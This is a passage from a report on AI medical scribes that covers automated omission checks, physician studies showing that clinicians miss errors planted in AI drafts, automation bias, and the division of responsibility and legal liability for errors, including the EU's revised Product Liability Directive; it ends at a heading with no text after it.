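### Listing the facts first

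A model judging a note does better with a specific question, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", than with "Is anything missing?" Earlier work by Grolleau and colleagues suggested this. Their jury of models checked summaries for key facts that clinicians had listed, and its verdicts agreed very closely with a majority vote of seven physicians (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). But it isn't practical for physicians to write such a list for every draft, because they could use that time to write the note themselves.

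Fox and colleagues had models write the list. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes facts that are duplicated or unsupported and grades the rest by how much harm their absence could do.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software takes a second look at any that seem to be missing.
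4. The software flags the note if a fact graded critical is absent.

In a test on 47 consultations, flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of notes with an omission. Setting a threshold on the share of facts each note contained caught 7.6%, with the same number of false alarms and the same verdicts on individual facts. One missing fact among 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

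Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. The list therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

The researchers also got good results from a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them one by one. The prompt-rewriting software wrote this prompt, which worked only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering.

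| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged (false-alarm rate) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The pipeline's more informative flags may justify its price. A clinician can act on a flag such as "Check whether the note records the allergy to clindamycin" in a few seconds, but can only respond to a score of 9 out of 10 by rereading the note.

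The pipeline may score well only because it resembles the method the researchers used to build the test. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts got a similar paired score, which partly answers this concern. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the researchers and had designed the test. The same physician initially agreed with the pipeline's "critical" grade for only one of ten flagged facts, though all ten seemed clinically important.

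#### Omissions that still escape

Both methods miss almost every omission when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another. For example, if the allergy line is blank but the plan says "avoid amoxicillin, allergic to penicillin", the checker finds the allergy in the plan and marks it as present. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four.

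A blank allergy line is a less serious error when the note lists the allergy under another heading than when it omits the allergy entirely, but a prescriber who reads only that line will still miss the allergy. In 55 of the 61 cases in the full benchmark, the remaining mention was under a different heading from the one the researchers had deleted. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately but have not tested this.

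The pipeline is also designed to flag only critical omissions. When the researchers had it flag missing supporting facts too, it caught 59.0% of notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes routinely leave such details out.

Checking for missing facts is a poor way to find invented ones, since an invented drug doesn't make the note less complete. The pipeline's paired score for added or altered content was only 0.66, while the single prompt did well on both kinds of error. Anyone using the pipeline would need a separate check for hallucinations, such as an ordinary judge or a system like VeriFact.

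### What this means for 1,000 notes

In Fox and colleagues' census, 15.4% of scribe notes contained a verified omission. At that rate, if a clinic ran 1,000 notes through one of these checks, 154 would contain a verified omission and 846 would not. The pipeline would catch 24.6% of the 154, or about 38, and miss the other 116. It would also wrongly flag 2.7% of the 846, or about 23. Roughly three in five of the 61 flags would be correct.

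The single prompt would catch about 57 omissions, miss 97 and flag 52 sound notes. It would catch about 50% more omissions than the pipeline, but nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are uncertain. The pipeline's 2.7% comes from three flags on 112 complete notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, or between 8 and 64 false alarms in this example.

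#### Benchmark rates and real scribes

These rates come from notes that the researchers had completed and then introduced one error into. Fox and colleagues also ran both checks on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error of any kind. The table applies both sets of rates to the same 1,000 notes.

| Check | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | Sound notes flagged |
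|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark rates (24.6% and 2.7%) | 38 | 116 | 23 |
| Single prompt, benchmark rates (36.9% and 6.2%) | 57 | 97 | 52 |
| Pipeline, rates on scribes' notes (51.7% and 22.4%) | 80 | 74 | 190 |
| Single prompt, rates on scribes' notes (85.1% and 44.2%) | 131 | 23 | 374 |

Both checks caught many more omissions in the scribes' notes but also raised far more false alarms. With the single prompt, the clinic would have to recheck about half of its notes.

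The main reason is that ordinary notes leave out many things. The pipeline checked for about the same number of facts in both sets, but it marked an average of 2.0 as missing from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. A rule that depends on sound notes being complete will therefore flag ordinary notes constantly.

Some of the false alarms may be real omissions. The census used a strict review standard, so a note without a verified error can still lack something that a clinician would want. The detection rates are also uncertain because notes with an omission often had other errors, and the single prompt's score doesn't show which error lowered it. The pipeline's flags can be compared with the census findings. In 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline flagged correctly, it identified the omission that the panel verified.

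A clinic can reduce false alarms by lowering the threshold. When the researchers flagged only notes that scored below 8, instead of below 10, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of sound notes. That would mean about 50 omissions caught and 44 false alarms per 1,000 notes. They chose that threshold using the same notes they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. The right threshold also depends on the product, because the prompt's false-alarm rate at the original threshold ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

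Even these notes came from simulated consultations. Before switching on such a check, a clinic would need a sample of its own notes that clinicians have compared with the recordings, and a new sample whenever the vendor changes the scribe.

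## What clinician review catches and misses

Automated checks leave many errors in a draft, so hospitals rely on the clinician who signs it, and guidance such as NHS England's requires that review. A signed draft is supposed to be safe because a qualified person has checked it. For any particular error, that holds only if five conditions are met:

1. The clinician has the evidence that would reveal the error.
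2. The clinician has time to compare the draft with that evidence.
3. The clinician actually looks.
4. The clinician recognises the error.
5. The clinician corrects it without adding another.

If any of these five conditions fails, the error reaches the patient or the record. Suppose each condition holds for 90% of the errors that met the earlier conditions. Review would then correct 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of errors. The 90% is invented, but the calculation shows that a process with no obviously weak step can still miss about two errors in five.

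Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that most studies of AI scribes in use measure documentation time and workload, which don't show whether clinicians catch errors.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

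- a mistake in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed drafts that included four with errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

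Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. They either didn't see the problem or didn't think it needed fixing.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe.

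The study is small, and its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to real clinics. If seven of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 57%. The four errors are also a tiny sample of the mistakes a model can make, and the researchers chose them.

Physicians in practice may take more care than in a simulation because a real child is ill, or less because 40 other messages are waiting. They can also ignore a draft, as clinicians in the live pilots usually did. Even so, a catch rate of one in three is far below what a signature implies, so the burden of proof is on anyone who relies on review alone.

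### When review worked

The best evidence that review can work comes from an older technology, speech recognition. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

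| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall in notes with a significant error, from 63.6% to 7.8%, as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to drafts. It does, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose edits reduced the number of such notes from 138 to 32. The physicians' edits then reduced it to 17. With ambient scribes, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the physician alone reviews the software's text.

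The transcriptionists met the first three conditions because they had the recording and checking was their job. The physicians signed the text a median of nearly a day after getting it back. One signed note included an instruction to give oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours for pain. The physician had dictated "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician noticed that the words were missing.

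Old dictation errors were also easier to spot in one respect, because speech recognition produced phrases that look wrong to any reader, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" (for "serial"). When a language model invents a finding, it usually describes it in a fluent sentence.

### Does the clinician have the evidence and the time?

A clinician answering a portal message can see the patient's words on the same screen, but one checking an ambient note may have to rely on memory unless the software shows the transcript, as g-AMIE's does.

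Clinicians sometimes miss errors because they never had the evidence needed to detect them. For example, a clinician who speaks no Spanish could read a note carefully and still not notice the interpreter errors that Rabotin and colleagues scripted.

Review time is harder to judge because software records only some of it. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) studied a scribe used at the healthcare provider Capio's Swedish clinics. Some of the researchers work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe. Clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing a note, measured from the first change to the last. This includes interruptions but leaves out any reading before the first change or after the last.

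This figure excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians may have accepted those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the record system or discarded them. Editing time did not fall significantly as clinicians gained experience, which is weak evidence that they were not becoming more careless. But the median would exclude any notes they stopped editing altogether.

O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians took much longer to edit each draft, an average of 4.5 minutes. About two-thirds of the scribe users in the survey *Ambient AI in Primary Care* see at least 26 patients a day. Editing 26 notes would take about 40 minutes at 93 seconds each and nearly two hours at 4.5 minutes each.

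Review also reduces the time that scribes save. Adopters in the five-site *JAMA* study saved 16 minutes per eight hours of patient time, so one more minute of checking on each of 16 notes would use up that saving.

### What clinicians say they check

*Ambient AI in Primary Care* asked 141 UK GPs who use AI scribes about errors. About a third (32%) said they saw errors often or always, and 44% found them in 10% to 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Half thought the errors were insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

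GPs who correct very little may have excellent drafts, or they may not be checking them. The survey results don't show which, because GPs can report only the errors they notice. GPs most often said that errors were more common in consultations with several people in the room (38%) and for patients with complex histories (35%), which suggests that extra checking would be worthwhile in those cases.

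For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient if it had gone into the record uncorrected.

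Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Users who had come across a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Trust may lead users to check less, or checking less may give them fewer reasons to lose trust. The 30% of outputs that users didn't check could be low-risk texts, although the most common uses were referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries, whose readers often hadn't seen the care described.

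These samples are small. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the 70% is more likely to be too high than too low. Even if it is accurate, nearly a third of the outputs did not get a full check.

### What clinicians actually change

Comparisons of drafts with final notes show that many clinicians read the drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Forty percent of the passages included changes to tests or procedures, 30% to symptoms, 27% to medication and 26% to diagnoses. Changes to terminology or tone were much less common. One clinician replaced "Keppra one pump" with a dose of 500 mg.

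The same group then interviewed 30 frequent or expert users about why they edited the drafts. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians described removing a spouse's transplant from the patient's history and deleting a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy that began when a nurse walked in. They also restored uncertainty that the drafts had left out. One complained, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive".

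Neither study shows how many errors the clinicians missed. The first sampled only edited notes and compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings. Clinicians also edit for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. They shorten paragraphs, add details that insurers want and write "low suspicion for lupus" to protect themselves if the disease turns up later.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well a clinician checks a draft. In the UC Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat surgeons gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they graded, according to Taylor and colleagues. Yet among notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 34% in that specialty, compared with 8% in family practice, presumably because the surgeons wanted a different style of note.

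Clinicians can be good at catching a blatant fabrication. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the false procedures, and the least experienced one left them in. This pattern may be chance, since it comes from one error and six people, but it fits the fourth condition, that a clinician has to know enough about the case to see that something is wrong.

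Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a good correction either, as physicians' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses showed.

### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader must notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and conclude that difficulty spotting omissions seems characteristic of machine judges.

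The counts from the experiment support Fox and colleagues. Twenty physicians with four errors each had 80 chances to miss one, and they missed two-thirds on average, or about 53. Thirteen misses per error already account for 52 of those, so the two omissions, the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, can't have been much harder to catch than the drug name and the vaccine advice. Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, which implies 15 misses and differs from that average by only a physician or two.

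Zhou and colleagues' data allow a similar comparison for dictated notes. The table shows the errors present before and after the physician's own review.

| Error | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24% |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18% |
| Wrong words | 171 | 99 | 42% |

Physicians corrected wrong words more often than missing ones, but were no better at correcting added words than missing ones. This may be because a wrong word often makes a sentence nonsensical, while a sentence with an added or missing word can still read smoothly. Most of these errors involved ordinary English, so a missing word was usually much less serious than a missing allergy.

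Clinicians seem to miss omissions and false statements about equally often when reviewing replies, so the common claim that they miss omissions more often is unproven. Notes from ambient scribes could be different, because the clinician has to check them against memory of a conversation rather than a message on the screen. A doctor reviewing a note at 6 p.m. may not notice that it omits a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned at 9 a.m., but a false "dose doubled" might still look odd.

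Even if clinicians catch omissions and false statements equally well, signed notes may contain more omissions because drafts do. Physicians do notice many omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Such reports include only the omissions that physicians noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how many were missed.

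### How a draft can steer the person checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less carefully for contrary evidence. It can lead a clinician to act on a false statement in a draft, or to overlook a danger because the draft doesn't mention it. Raka and colleagues argue that clinicians have to select and order the facts when they write a note themselves, but can easily accept a fluent note quickly when they only read it.

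Clinicians may miss more errors when a tool is usually reliable, because someone who has read 50 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one next. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians relaxed because most of the 18 drafts were sound.

A better model can still reduce harm overall, even if it makes clinicians less attentive. Suppose 50 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss two-thirds of them, so about 33 get through. If a better model halved the number of faulty drafts to 25, only 25 would get through even if clinicians became so complacent that they missed every one. At that original miss rate, cutting the number of errors by more than a third reduces harm no matter how much less carefully clinicians review the drafts.

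A draft may also change what the clinician thinks about. A physician replying from scratch to the parent of a sick child has to ask what could be causing the illness, but one who is given a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses may ask only whether it is well written. Medical Economics lists two related explanations: confirmation bias, where the draft agrees with what the physician already suspects, and functional fixedness, where a plausible answer makes alternatives harder to see.

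Biro's experiment is consistent with these explanations but can't establish them. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so it is unknown how many would have missed the ketoacidosis from the parent's message alone. Fatigue or a gap in knowledge could also explain why physicians missed it. The errors in the drug name and vaccine advice are stronger evidence of over-reliance, since a physician writing from scratch would be unlikely to make those exact mistakes.

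Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning physicians to answer the same messages with or without a draft, then counting the questions each reply contains and the dangerous conditions it mentions. The counts would also show whether drafts lead physicians to leave out questions they would otherwise have asked, even when every statement in the reply is correct.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

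A second reader with access to the source has the best record of catching errors. Transcriptionists removed about 94% of the errors in the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, with a median turnaround of an hour. O'Kane and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for ambient scribes, in which human scribes reviewed the AI's notes. A measure of clinicians' billable work rose by 12.1% in that service, but this figure reflects productivity and doesn't show whether the notes were more accurate.

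A second reader without the source would probably help less. If two clinicians each missed two-thirds of errors independently, 44% would get past both. But they would tend to overlook the same plausible-sounding errors, so the real figure would be higher.

Source links like NYU Langone's help with the first two conditions, but clinicians have to click on them, and their effect on how many errors clinicians catch is still unknown.

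Highlighting uncertain passages doesn't ensure that clinicians will check them. In the dictated notes, transcriptionists marked words they couldn't make out with a conspicuous row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that some clinicians review their notes superficially or not at all. Software could block signing until the clinician resolves each mark, but it can highlight only text it rates as uncertain, so a fabrication it rated as certain would go unmarked.

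Some products are designed to make clinicians review drafts. Tandem's scribe imposes a waiting period before a note can go into the record, and managers can see how often each site's clinicians edit. Clinicians can wait without reading the note, and Sanmark and colleagues didn't compare clinicians with and without the waiting period, so its effect is unknown. A clinician could satisfy a rule requiring at least one edit by moving a comma, and participants in Biro's experiment left errors in place even when they did edit.

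Training clinicians to catch errors has a good rationale but no results yet. Raka and colleagues propose simulated consultations after which trainees correct notes containing planted errors. Trainees would also estimate how many errors they caught and compare that with the actual number. This could be useful for physicians like those in Biro's study, who missed most of the errors but thought the drafts were safe. Raka and colleagues also looked at public material from 25 leading US medical schools and found only two with AI in the core curriculum. None of the curricula they identified explicitly covered ambient scribes.

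Planting errors in drafts would be valuable even if the training failed, because it would show what a hospital's reviewers miss. If twenty clinicians each checked five faulty drafts, the hospital would have 100 attempts, enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise in practice, because each clinician's five results are related. The exercise needs practice records, because a planted error left in a real record could hurt someone.

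No trial has tested protected time for reviewing drafts, but a clinician with 26 notes and no gap between patients can't use links or training without it. Hospitals that bought a scribe to fit in more visits will find that time hard to provide. They would need less of it if they reserved it for discharge summaries, visits with an interpreter and complicated histories rather than providing it for every note.

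### Do flags weaken attention to everything else?

An automated flag should help a clinician with the passage it marks, but it might also lead the clinician to assume that software has already checked the rest. Fox and colleagues measured which notes their checks flagged, but not how carefully clinicians then read the notes that passed. A rough calculation shows how large the second effect would have to be to outweigh the first.

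Of the 1,000 notes in the previous section, 154 contain a verified omission. If clinicians catch a third of these unaided, as they did with the errors in Biro's drafts, they find about 51. The fact-listing pipeline, at its benchmark rate, would flag 38 of the 154. If clinicians act on every correct flag and still catch a third of the other 116, the total rises to about 77.

The flags would do net harm only if the catch rate in unflagged notes fell from 33% to below about 11.5%. That would be a severe loss of attention, but it could happen if a tired clinician assumes that unflagged notes need no checking.

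The calculation optimistically assumes that clinicians respond to every flag. The question marks left in dictated notes make this doubtful, and with the pipeline's much higher false-alarm rate on real scribe output, clinicians might soon dismiss flags unread. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate for replies holds for notes.

A randomised test could replace these assumptions. Researchers would give clinicians the same drafts with or without flags, plant errors in both flagged and unflagged passages, and compare how many errors each group catches in the unflagged passages.

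## Who answers for an error

Some errors will get past the agents, the automated checks and the clinician, and a few will harm a patient. When people then ask who is responsible, they may mean any of three things. Responsibility for a task means having the job of doing it, such as reading a draft before signing it. Accountability means having to explain what went wrong and put it right. Legal liability means having to compensate the person who was harmed.

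Three versions of the dizzy patient's story show how these can fall on different parties.

- In the invented examination, a scribe writes "heart sounds normal", though nobody listened to the patient's heart, and the clinician signs the note. The next doctor relies on it and doesn't look for the narrowed heart valve that is causing the dizziness.
- In the missing allergy, the hospital never connected its allergy list to the summary tool. The discharge summary leaves out the penicillin allergy, and another doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.
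- In the lost dissent, a pharmacy agent correctly blames the dizziness on low blood sodium caused by the tablet. Two other agents blame low blood pressure, and the clinician sees only their conclusion.

| Case | Whose task was it? | Who can explain and correct it? | Who might be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented examination | The clinician's, to check the note | The clinician can correct the note, but only the maker can investigate why the software wrote it | The clinician and employer, perhaps the maker |
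| Missing allergy | The hospital's, to connect the list, and the prescriber's, to ask about allergies | The hospital | The hospital, perhaps the prescriber |
| Lost dissent | The maker's, to design how agents settle disagreements, and the clinician's, to choose the treatment | The maker, if the agents' messages still exist | The maker, perhaps the clinician |

Something like the first case has already happened. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports on a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. The doctor can correct such a letter but probably can't explain how the false claim got into it.

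### The case for holding each party to account

Of the signing clinician, the hospital and the software's maker, only the clinician has met the patient. The clinician knows whether they listened to the patient's heart, and the hospital and the maker can't find that out from the note. A signature also gives the patient a named person to ask and lets the next doctor rely on the note without repeating every examination. If clinicians could disown what the software wrote, a signed note would be little more reliable than a draft.

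The hospital chose the tool, decided which parts of the record to connect and set the number of patients per clinic. An employed doctor usually can't change any of these. One decision by the hospital also affects thousands of documents. Connecting the allergy list, for example, would protect every patient with an allergy, not just those whose clinician is alert.

The maker controls the model, the prompts and the way agents combine their answers. A clinic that deletes two examinations the model invented may not suspect a wider fault, but a maker that gets corrections from 500 clinics can see the pattern and fix it for everyone. Having to pay for errors gives the maker a reason to look for them. Its control is limited, though, because it can't examine the patient or force a hospital to connect the allergy list.

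Many clinicians expect to take the blame for errors. "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor," one psychiatrist said in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. But a clinician may be blamed for an error without having any real control over it. Physicians in Biro's simulation missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, and a GP with 26 notes a day may have no time to check them. If most competent clinicians would miss an error, making them responsible for catching it establishes whom to blame but does little to protect patients.

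Clinicians do have some control, since they can stop using a scribe or write the note themselves. That answers the objection fairly well for the invented examination, which the clinician could have quickly caught from memory, but poorly for the lost dissent, because the screen showed no sign of disagreement. It seems fairest to hold clinicians accountable for what they could have caught with the evidence and time they had, and the hospital and the maker accountable for providing both. The law only partly assigns responsibility this way.

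### Negligence

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A breach means doing worse than a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, lay juries usually decide whether there was a breach after hearing experts from both sides. German judges rely heavily on independent experts they appoint.

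A clinician who signed a note recording a heart examination that never took place would struggle to show reasonable care. The patient would still have to prove that the false entry caused harm, for example by showing that the next doctor would have listened to the heart if the note hadn't mentioned an examination.

In the case of the lost dissent, much would depend on whether the low sodium result was in the chart. If it was, an expert might well say that a careful clinician prescribing this tablet would have looked for it, whatever the software concluded. The clinician would have a better defence if the system had drawn on material they couldn't see.

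A hospital can be liable both for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability) and for its own. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent procedures and auditing among the hospital's own duties. The missing allergy fits a claim for the hospital's own negligence, because the hospital could have prevented the error even if every employee had done their job properly.

A maker can also be liable for negligence, but the patient would have to show that the company designed, tested or described the software carelessly. The company holds most of the evidence for that.

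No court has yet decided how these rules apply to an AI scribe's error. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such lawsuits often take a long time to move through the legal system.

Insurers expect clinicians to be the main target of claims. Deepika Srivastava, introduced on a Medical Economics podcast as chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, believes physicians "bear the biggest risk". The Texas Medical Liability Trust, another insurer, warns that clinicians may come to approve notes without reading them critically. These forecasts come from companies that benefit when doctors are careful, but that also set the price of cover. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, half of the UK GPs using scribes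 were "slightly concerned" about medicolegal risk.

Some commentators think physicians could one day be negligent for not using an AI tool that would have prevented an error, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. That standard is far from applying to current scribes, but it might come to apply to an inexpensive and accurate check for missing allergies.

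### How mock jurors assign blame

Researchers have tested how people judge doctors who use AI for diagnosis and treatment rather than documentation. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to imagine a lawsuit over a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

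| | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference. Following AI advice therefore seems to offer doctors some protection when the advice is conventional. That protection probably wouldn't extend to signing a false statement, because careful doctors can disagree about a dose but not about whether an examination took place.

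*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. They blamed the radiologist less if they saw data on the AI's precision. By analogy, a clinician who dismisses a correct "allergy missing" flag could be in a worse position than one who never received a flag. Evidence that most of the tool's flags are false alarms might help the clinician's defence.

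Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people each read one of two versions of a case where a radiologist using AI missed a brain bleed. Participants were 22 percentage points less likely to side against the radiologist if the radiologist had looked at the scan twice instead of once. A hospital's workflow can therefore change how much blame its doctors get, even when the injury is the same. The participants judged short written cases without hearing witnesses or deliberating, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

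### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability lets a patient claim against a maker without proving carelessness, but the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

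Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A scribe that went on sale in 2025 could still move to the new rules if an update substantially modified it. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a substantially modified product counts as newly available from the date of the modification. Replacing the underlying model might be a substantial modification if it creates risks that the maker didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, but routine updates presumably would not be.

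#### Who counts as a manufacturer

The company that sells the scribe is a manufacturer, even if it runs the software in the cloud. The company that supplies the underlying model can also be liable if the model is a component and its defect made the scribe defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer.

A hospital that only buys a scribe is not a manufacturer, so a patient with the missing allergy would normally have to sue it for negligence. But the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the preamble mentions products made for publicly funded services. A European hospital that builds its own drafting tool, as the Mayo Clinic did in the United States, could therefore be liable as its maker. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased tool without the maker's consent could also be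 liable as its maker.

#### What makes a scribe defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and under the law's preamble this includes foreseeable lapses of concentration by machine operators. A patient's lawyer could argue that a busy clinician skimming a fluent note is just as foreseeable. A maker can't escape liability simply by displaying "review all output" on the screen, because warnings don't make a defective product safe.

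The maker can respond that everyone knows scribes make mistakes, and that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Courts will have to decide how many errors the public should expect. Almost anyone would see an invented heart examination as a malfunction, but they may not see the omission of a borderline detail that way. If a company sells a checker designed to prevent harm, the checker's failure to prevent it also counts in deciding whether it is defective.

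Makers may also rely on a sentence in the directive's preamble that information is not a product, and argue that the false note is information. The patient could answer that the claim concerns the software that wrote the note, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. The patient's argument seems better, since otherwise the directive would cover hardly any software that produces text, but no court has ruled on the question.

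#### How the patient can prove it

If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows the defect or link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This would help in the case of the lost dissent, where few patients could show why one agent's answer prevailed. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

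The directive doesn't let a maker reduce its liability because a third party, such as a clinician, contributed to the damage. If the scribe was defective and the clinician negligently missed the error, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it under national law.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A false record of drug use that causes only embarrassment would not qualify, though the patient might have a claim under data protection law.

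Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for hallucinations in general, because they are well known. Most of the countries with draft laws have kept it, but Finland's draft leaves it out, according to the law firm Covington (2025, updated June 2026).

Each country also has to pass its own law before the rules apply there. By June, Hungary had done so, and nine others, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. An injured patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

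National negligence law still governs claims against hospitals and clinicians. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers still disagree about whether to revive such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

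#### The American contrast

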